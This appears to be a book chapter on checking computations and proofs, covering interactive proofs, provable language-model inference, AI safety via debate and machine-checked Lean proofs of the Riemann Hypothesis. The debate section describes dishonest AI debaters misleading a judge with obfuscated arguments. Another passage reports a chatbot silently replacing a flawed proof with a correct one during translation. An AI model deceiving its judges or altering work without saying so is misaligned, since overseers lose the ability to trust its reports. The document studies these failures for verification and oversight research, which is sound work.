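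One round takes $3n^2$ multiplications. Twenty rounds with $n = 10{,}000$ take $6 \times 10^9$, less than 1% of the schoolbook total, and a wrong product passes all of them with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Some methods of multiplying matrices are faster than the schoolbook one, but no known method needs only about $n^2$ steps. The guarantee holds against any supplier who can't predict $r$. A supplier who knew that $r$ would be $(1, 0)$ could put anything in the second column undetected.

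### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' checker needs nothing more from the supplier after receiving $C$. Checking other claims can require several rounds of questions and answers. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed around 1990 how a powerful prover can convince a weak verifier in this way that a formula has a particular number of solutions. The number may be zero, so the method also works for unsatisfiable formulas, which probably don't all have short certificates.

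Take the three-variable formula from the discussion of satisfiability, "$(x_1$ or $x_2)$ and (not $x_1$ or $x_3)$ and (not $x_2$ or not $x_3)$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, we can turn it into a polynomial with one factor for each bracket:

$$g(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(1 - x_1 + x_1x_3)(1 - x_2x_3).$$

A factor equals 1 if its bracket holds and 0 if it doesn't. So $g$ is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment, and the sum of its eight values is the number of solutions. The prover claims that this sum is 2. The verifier could add up eight values, but not the $2^{300}$ values of a formula with 300 variables, so it checks the claim one variable at a time.

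1. The prover adds up $g$ over the four choices of $x_2$ and $x_3$, leaves $x_1$ open, and sends the result, $1 + x_1 - x_1^2$. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 both times, and confirms that these add up to 2. It then picks a random number for $x_1$, say 3, where the polynomial equals $-5$.
2. The prover must now show that the values of $g$ with $x_1 = 3$ add up to $-5$. It sends $-3 - x_2 + 2x_2^2$, which gives $-3$ at 0 and $-2$ at 1, as required. The verifier picks $x_2 = 5$, where this polynomial equals 42.
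3. The prover sends $14 - 91x_3 + 105x_3^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 28. They add up to 42. The verifier picks $x_3 = 2$ and gets 252.
4. The verifier computes $g(3, 5, 2) = (-7) \times 4 \times (-9) = 252$ for itself and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims three solutions. The true first polynomial gives a total of 2, so the prover has to send a different one, such as $1 + 2x_1 - x_1^2$. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false one probably has the wrong value at a random point. At 3, it gives $-2$ instead of $-5$, and the prover then has to defend another false total. This continues until the verifier computes $g$ and sees the mismatch, unless one of the random numbers is a point where the true and false polynomials agree.

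In practice both sides keep only remainders after division by a large prime $p$, and the verifier picks its random numbers from 0 to $p - 1$. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,500 clauses of three entries each, the soundness error is at most $4{,}500/p$. The prime must exceed $2^{300}$ so that two different counts can't leave the same remainder. With a prime that large, the error is less than $10^{-86}$. The verifier reads 300 short polynomials and evaluates $g$ once. The prover does much more work, adding up about $2^{300}$ values with the obvious method.

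### Interactive proofs

Sum-check is an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai did so independently. The verifier runs in polynomial time, tosses coins, and exchanges messages with a prover with unlimited computing power. Some prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error as rare as we like.

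The verifier's coin tosses are essential. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out the entire conversation beforehand. The transcript would then be an ordinary certificate, so the problems with interactive proofs would be exactly those in NP.

Adi Shamir extended the sum-check method to prove that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, the polynomial-memory class from the discussion of Hex. PSPACE includes the question of who wins from a given Hex position, so a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a weak verifier that a player has a winning strategy, even without a short certificate. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, because a computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations and calculate the best prover's chance of success.

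This was a surprise because Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle with which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof. Many took that as a sign that ordinary unsatisfiable formulas have none either. Sum-check avoids the obstacle because it turns the formula's structure into a polynomial, whereas an oracle only gives answers and has no formula to convert.

### Proofs that need only a few readings

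The prover can also write down a single long proof from which the verifier samples a few bits. According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several colleagues proved in 1992, every "yes" case of an NP problem has a proof of this kind. The proof's length is polynomial, and the verifier reads the same number of bits however long it is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof. If the claim is false, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time, so the chance that a false claim passes 20 independent checks is at most about one in a million.

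In an ordinary proof with a million lines, such sampling would nearly always miss a single false line. A probabilistically checkable proof uses a code that gives different strings encodings that differ in many places. One simple code replaces a string with the parities of all groups of its digits, the same parities that served as hard-core bits. The strings 1010 and 1011 differ in only one of four digits but in eight of their 16 parities, so checking one random parity tells them apart half the time. A string of $n$ digits has $2^n$ parities, which is too many for a proof of polynomial length, so the theorem also relies on more compact codes.

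The theorem also limits how well fast methods can find approximate answers. An assignment chosen by tossing coins satisfies 7/8 of a formula's three-entry clauses on average. In 1997, Johan Håstad used probabilistically checkable proofs to show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee satisfying noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses, even when some assignment satisfies them all.

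Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that the verifier does not have to receive the long proof. The prover can send a short fingerprint of it, made with a hash function, and then reveal only the bits that the verifier asks for, along with evidence that they match the fingerprint. Micali removed the back-and-forth by letting the prover derive the verifier's questions from the fingerprint, much as in verifiable delay functions. The result is a short message that anyone can check at any time. But the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power, because one with unlimited power could find two proofs with the same fingerprint.

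### Delegated computation

A proof system that requires exponential work from the prover is impractical for hiring someone to do a computation. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. Their prover needs only time polynomial in the size of the computation.

The protocol represents the computation as a network of gates arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Sum-check turns this into a claim about the values in the layer below, and repeating this layer by layer leads to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly because it has the input. If the input has length $n$ and the network has $S$ gates in $d$ layers, the verifier's work is about $n + d$ times a power of $\log S$, provided the wiring is regular enough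 that the verifier needn't read all of it. As in sum-check, we can make the soundness error as small as we like by choosing the random numbers from a larger range, and this holds however much computing power the prover has.

This method saves the verifier the most work when a computation has many operations but few layers. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes $10^{12}$ multiplications but only about 15 layers, one for the multiplications and 14 for adding up the results in pairs. A billion successive squarings need at least a billion layers, so the method would save the verifier no work on them.

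*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes how later methods reduced the prover's work until it grew only in proportion to the computation, first for matrix products and then for networks in general. Large language models are a natural candidate for these methods because they consist mostly of matrix products.

### Proving which model replied

A customer who sends a prompt to a language model over the internet can't see which model answers it, and the provider could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released on 2 November 2026. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The provider then sends a reply with a proof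 that the committed weights produced that reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without learning the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives figures for a request of 1,024 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The proof takes up 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Producing the proofs takes roughly 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. This is still a big improvement on an earlier system, VerInf,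 which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

At the reported 110 tokens per second, one GPU proves 1,024 tokens in about nine seconds, so running the model on them without a proof uses around an eighth of a second of GPU time. The customer's check takes more than 100 times as long, but it needs only an ordinary processor. It also doesn't require the weights, which a provider may want to keep secret and which fill about 200 GB even in the compressed version the team used.

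The proof also doesn't fully establish that the model wrote a given reply. Solberg points out that by default it checks only one generated token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. A reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Language models often choose at random among the likelier tokens. Solberg writes that FlashProve doesn't check these choices, but Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve covers random choices made from a fixed seed. Solberg and Song are both developing rival systems.

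FlashProve proves statements about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial services use floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds at every step, so the result can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. A tiny difference can change one token and everything after it. According to Solberg, the whole-number version ranks a different next token first than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences occurred independently at the lower rate, the two versions would agree throughout a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times. In Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve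 the whole-number version or rely on the looser standard.

Solberg's own system, Sable, also requires the provider to serve a whole-number version of the model, but it proves entire replies, including the random choices, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and the soundness error is $2^{-103}$. The proofs are much larger, between 106 and 477 MiB, and they leak information about the weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Sable works with remainders modulo a prime of about $2^{31}$, so without limits on the size of the numbers, a prover could report a sum that is wrong by exactly that prime and still pass the check. Each equation in the proof therefore includes limits that rule this out.

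Song leaves the floating-point model as it is and proves only a random sample of the work. Like checking 20 entries of a matrix product, this can miss small amounts of cheating. With the default settings, the guarantee applies only to a provider that gets at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, wrong. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad half with probability $2^{-105}$. A provider could retry in private until a favourable sample came up, but even $2^{64}$ attempts would raise its chance of escaping detection only to about $2^{-41}$. Catching a provider that gets a tenth of the work wrong as reliably takes 691 samples from each pool.

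These proofs can confirm that the committed model produced a reply, but not that the reply is true. A commitment also does not show that the weights are any good. Song cites an attack in which a provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns, so running it takes very little computation.

Knowing where an answer came from can help predict whether it is correct. If a model answered 90% of questions of one type correctly in tests, 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that its answer to a new question of that type is right. This estimate relies on the model's past results and not on anything in the answer.

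*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes training models to prove that their answers are correct. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 64 could answer 4 and add that $64 - 5 \times 12 = 4$. The verifier confirms that 4 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that any common divisor of 12 and 64 also divides 4, so none is larger. A sound verifier rejects a wrong answer from any model with high probability on every input, but the training only makes it likely that the model can prove its answers on typical inputs. The approach needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which most questions put to language models don't have.

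### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to help a human judge answer questions they cannot answer alone. Two AI systems defend different answers in a series of short statements, and the judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

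Irving and colleagues analysed the idea by replacing the person with a polynomial-time judge. Such a judge can settle any problem in P without help, any problem in NP with one adviser who supplies an argument, and any problem in PSPACE with two debaters who both play perfectly.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a trillion steps. One of them states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the other accepts this, the error must be in the second half, and if not, they argue about the first half. After 40 rounds of this, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. A computation with 300 bits of memory can run for up to $2^{300}$ steps before it repeats itself, but settling a dispute about it takes about 300 rounds. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, the judge makes no random choices, because the opponent finds the error.

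Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program that was given only six pixels of an image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them to support rival answers.

The PSPACE result assumes debaters that always make the best move, which may require an impossible amount of computing. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2023 that debate can work with much less computing. An honest debater who has carried out a computation in full can find the false step in an opponent's account of it, even if the opponent is far more powerful. But people most want to use debate for questions where nobody can carry out the full computation.

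For those questions, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle in 2020, which they called obfuscated arguments. They had run into it in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater presents an argument with many steps, at least one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. For example, the dishonest debater could claim that a composite 600-digit number is prime, split the possible divisors into a million ranges, and assert that each range contains no divisor. The honest debater knows from the test for compositeness that at least one of these assertions is false. But anyone who could always identify a false one could factor the number, and a random guess may have only a one in a million chance of finding one.

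Here the judge could run the test too. In other debates there may be no such test, and then no simple rule helps the judge. A judge who accepts an argument whenever the opponent can't locate its flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, but one who rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere will reject long correct arguments along with the obfuscated ones.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until the remaining question is simple enough for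 the judge.

In the example, the estimator can give each assertion a probability of 99.9999%. A prover that doesn't know where the divisors are can't tell which estimate to attack. Multiplying the million probabilities gives only a 37% chance that every range is empty, so the argument no longer establishes that the number is prime. Like the prices of a logical inductor, the estimates don't have to be right, as long as an opponent with limited computing power can't exploit their errors.

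Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with roughly as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the judge answers the simplest questions reliably and that true claims have stable arguments, meaning that the probability of the conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of the smaller claims shift slightly. The argument with a million ranges is unstable. Even if the number were prime, an estimator could take a millionth off each probability, and the probability of the conclusion would again drop to 37%. The prover could hardly show that such small changes were mistakes. An honest prover would need another argument, such as one of the short certificates for primes known since the 1970s. Nobody has shown that true claims in fields such as medicine or economics generally have stable arguments. The theorem also describes what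 the best strategies achieve, and training might not lead AI systems to adopt them.

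## What a machine-checked proof makes certain

In a debate or an interactive proof, the checker examines only a small part of a long argument. If mathematicians write an argument out in complete formal detail, a computer can check every step. Gödel took this kind of check for granted when he asked von Neumann how fast a machine could find a proof. Programs called proof assistants help people write such proofs and then check them. Leonardo de Moura created one of them, Lean, in 2013, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

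### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. An introduction for programmers, overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, begins with this one:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The statement is "2 = 2", and "sorry" stands in for the missing proof. Lean accepts the line but prints a warning. Replacing "sorry" with "rfl", short for reflexivity, supplies a real proof, because everything equals itself.

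Lean treats every statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof that every multiple of 4 is even is a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. If we put in 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, we get a proof that 12 is even. If we put in a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3 instead, Lean rejects it because it has the wrong type. Lean checks a long proof by making many small comparisons like this one.

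Lean has two layers, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large program, the elaborator, fills in the steps that people leave out, and a much smaller program, the proof kernel, checks the result. A mistake in the elaborator may produce a faulty proof, but the kernel should reject it. So we need to trust the kernel, but not the elaborator or the author of the proof.

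Every proof also has to start from assumptions, and Lean has three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets us treat related objects as a single object, as we do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets us pick a member of any collection that isn't empty, even without a rule for picking it. Anyone can add further axioms, including the theorem they want to prove, and Lean will then accept a one-line proof of it. This is easy to catch because a single command lists every axiom a proof uses. The list also shows whether the proof contains a "sorry".

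### Four questions to ask

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs Xena, a blog about Lean. Its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code.

1. Is the formal statement the one that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
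3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is the claim that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the claim is false, but Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. This error is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true simply because no numbers meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

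An expert can read a two-line statement in a minute, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard's example is the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that the proof exists. This makes sense for a classification, because a statement that included a wrong group or left one out would probably be false and so have no proof.

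The Lean code published with a paper sometimes doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, this is true of around 38 of those. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that "Lean code accompanies the paper" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

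### The Riemann Hypothesis

For numbers $s$ above 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part ½, so that all of them lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Their positions determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

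Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, contains a one-line version of the conjecture. In ordinary notation, it is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne -2, -4, -6, \ldots,\quad s \ne 1 \;\implies\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The condition $s \ne 1$ is there because Lean requires every function to have a value at every input. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof.

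Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He posted it on 20 November as roughly 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note but no proof in prose. The code covers five theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

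An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard part and two easier ones. The hard part is to prove that certain weighted sums over the primes up to $x$ cannot rise much above $\sqrt{x}$ anywhere in certain long stretches of numbers, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict this bound. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

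*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks at MIT. The times are in UTC on 20 November.

| Check | Result | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | All 175,187 files compile without errors | 16:43 |
| Axioms | The five theorems use only the three standard ones | not given |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | Accepts every file | about 18:17 |
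| nanoda, a separately written kernel | Accepts the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche, another kernel | Accepts 1,468,418 definitions and theorems after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| con-leche's comparison tool | All five theorems match the intended statements | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another kernel | Accepts every file, five of them only with a higher step limit | about 21:55 |

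Compiling Lean code can run other programs that the author has put in it, and in principle these could interfere with the result. To avoid this, the replay uses separate kernels that read an exported copy of the finished proof, a 62-gigabyte data file that can't run anything.

Sutherland used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the checks. Rubinstein also used it to repeat most of them at the University of Waterloo, finishing on 21 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The use of Claude is not a serious worry here because the verdicts came from the kernels, not from Claude's opinion of the proof, and both mathematicians published what others need to run the checks again.

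At 22:05 on the first day, the official kernel was still checking the exported copy, and a second comparison tool had not finished. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported that both had succeeded and that all four of Buzzard's questions had good answers. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file.

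A later Hindustan Times article, which quotes a post from 24 November, reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that the formal statements correctly expressed the problems. This was wrong for the Riemann Hypothesis, because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement and two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. The article also covered a proof about fluids that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released the same day. The communities' announcement does not cover that proof, and the proof's online files were still missing a numerical certificate it depends on.

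On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels in five hours, and all of them accepted it. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, nobody had documented a fundamental error in the original proof by the end of November.

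The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. The listing therefore does not indicate doubt about the proof.

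### Trusting the kernel

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 someone used AI to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a short demonstration of the problem. An out-of-date copy of nanoda also accepted the false proof because of a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier.

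De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that people must use current versions. The Riemann proof passed several up-to-date kernels written by different authors in different programming languages. It could be wrong only if all of those kernels contain errors that happen to let this proof through.

We can't turn this into an exact soundness error, as we can for Freivalds' test, because programs may share their mistakes. The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as the official one in July because its developer had copied that part of the design. For the Riemann proof, experts have given their judgement instead of a calculated probability. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong with the proof was "approximately zero". James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times he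 was 98 or 99% certain.

Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A contradiction in set theory would also undermine much of the rest of mathematics.

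### When the code and the prose differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the Clay prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had found such a flow, and released a paper and Lean code.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that they don't match. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first $m$ derivatives of one function using $m + 4$ derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs $m + 5$, and its proof sums a different series. A Lean estimate of the fluid's pressure also involves a quantity that doesn't appear in the written version, and its proof uses a different argument.

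Bastounis and colleagues also give a much simpler example. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The wrong proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which would make it −1 at $x = 0$, where it is really 1. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but not whether the proof the chatbot received was correct.

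Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but conclude that it still needs ordinary peer review. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen also thinks that the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with the mismatches. If it is right, the Lean proof has been checked, but mathematicians still have to read the written one.

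A faulty formal statement does much more damage, because the kernel may then have checked a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Another prize problem concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, and OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists. According to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If that is right, checking the proof with more kernels would not help, because the proof itself has no gap.

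Mathematicians have also debated whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem answers the original question. The theorem concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes. The official problem allows a smooth force, but blow-up without one would be a stronger result, which Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed in November.

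Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text, and that the task is even harder than telling whether programs stop. Experts can still agree on what one particular line means, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis years before the proof.

### What the theorem lets us predict

Now that the Riemann Hypothesis is a theorem, we know that every zero of the zeta function anyone computes will have real part exactly ½, apart from those at −2, −4 and so on. If a computer reports a zero somewhere else, we should look for a mistake in that computation before we doubt the proof.

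Mathematicians already expected this, because computers had confirmed that the first 12 trillion or so zeros above the real axis lie on the line. But a long run of successes can mislead. Past the first few numbers, the number of primes up to $x$ is slightly smaller than a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral $\operatorname{li}(x)$, for every $x$ that anyone has checked. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes overtakes the estimate infinitely often. The first time is probably near $10^{316}$, which is far too large to reach by counting primes.

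The theorem fixes only one of a zero's two coordinates. The first three zeros above the real axis have heights of about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01, and we have to compute these. Even so, we can estimate how many there will be. The number of zeros up to height $T$ is close to

$$\frac{T}{2\pi}\ln\frac{T}{2\pi e} + \frac{7}{8},$$

which is about 29.0 for $T = 100$, and there are in fact 29. This formula was proved long ago and does not depend on the Riemann Hypothesis.

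The theorem also gives us part of an answer that nobody has computed. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ above 2,657 the number of primes up to $x$ differs from $\operatorname{li}(x)$ by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

Nobody has counted the primes up to $10^{40}$, but a computer can calculate an estimate, $\operatorname{li}(10^{40})$, almost instantly. The estimate is off by less than $4 \times 10^{20}$, so we now know roughly the first 17 of the count's 39 digits, though finding the rest still requires a count.

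The generalised version also has consequences for algorithms. In 1976 Gary Miller published a primality test that runs in polynomial time without random choices, but its answers were certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis held. The modern form of the test tries every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$, or about 10.6 million bases for a 1,000-digit number $n$. A proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions makes it certain that a number passing for all of these bases is prime.

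Being able to check a proof did not make it possible to predict one. Before October 2026, anyone with Lean and Mathlib could reliably recognise a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but they could not predict from this what the proof would look like. The check accepts both Alpöge's proof, which has 17.4 million lines, and Sernau's, which has 76,000. Alpöge chose the general approach but did not foresee all of his proof. It uses a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

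### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers first argued about proofs of this kind in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken reduced it to nearly 2,000 special cases, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check.

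In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that accepting this result changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, can be put into a formal system, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. We believe that part because we have evidence from experience, as in physics, that the computer and its program work properly. So if we count the four-colour theorem as known, some mathematical knowledge rests on experiment.

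Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs, even when no one else can follow his reasoning. He compared this to accepting "the computer says" as a step. He thought that, unlike the Martians, we have good reasons for our trust, but that these reasons are still ordinary and fallible.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being surveyable lets us check that something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one, and that computers give us another way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected the same year that relying on experience was nothing new. Anyone who accepts the result of a long calculation on paper trusts that the person doing it didn't make a mistake, and this trust also rests on experience. Tyler Burge later argued that we can rely on computers, as we rely on our memories,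 without turning mathematics into an empirical science.

Human readers aren't always more reliable than machines. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees reviewed the proof for four years and ended up 99% sure it was right. Hales then began a project to check it with proof assistants, which took from 2003 to 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

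These projects weaken part of Tymoczko's argument. In 1976 people had to trust a program written for one theorem, whereas a kernel is a small program that checks proofs of every kind and has been examined by many people. Each step of the Riemann proof is also simple enough for a person to check, although no one could check them all. Tymoczko is still right that we depend on physical machines working correctly. But Detlefsen and Luker seem right that this is a difference of degree, and in the Kepler case the machines left less doubt than the referees did.

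### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Following a proof used to be the only way to check it, and people who follow a proof usually learn something about why the theorem is true. With Lean, mathematicians can check a proof without gaining that understanding. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense.

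Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released it in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called the decision "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of all possible books and doesn't claim to have written it.

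Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians cared more about the ideas they hoped a proof would bring than about confirmation that it was true. Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought that a correct proof, once understood, could work like a Rosetta Stone by completing a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

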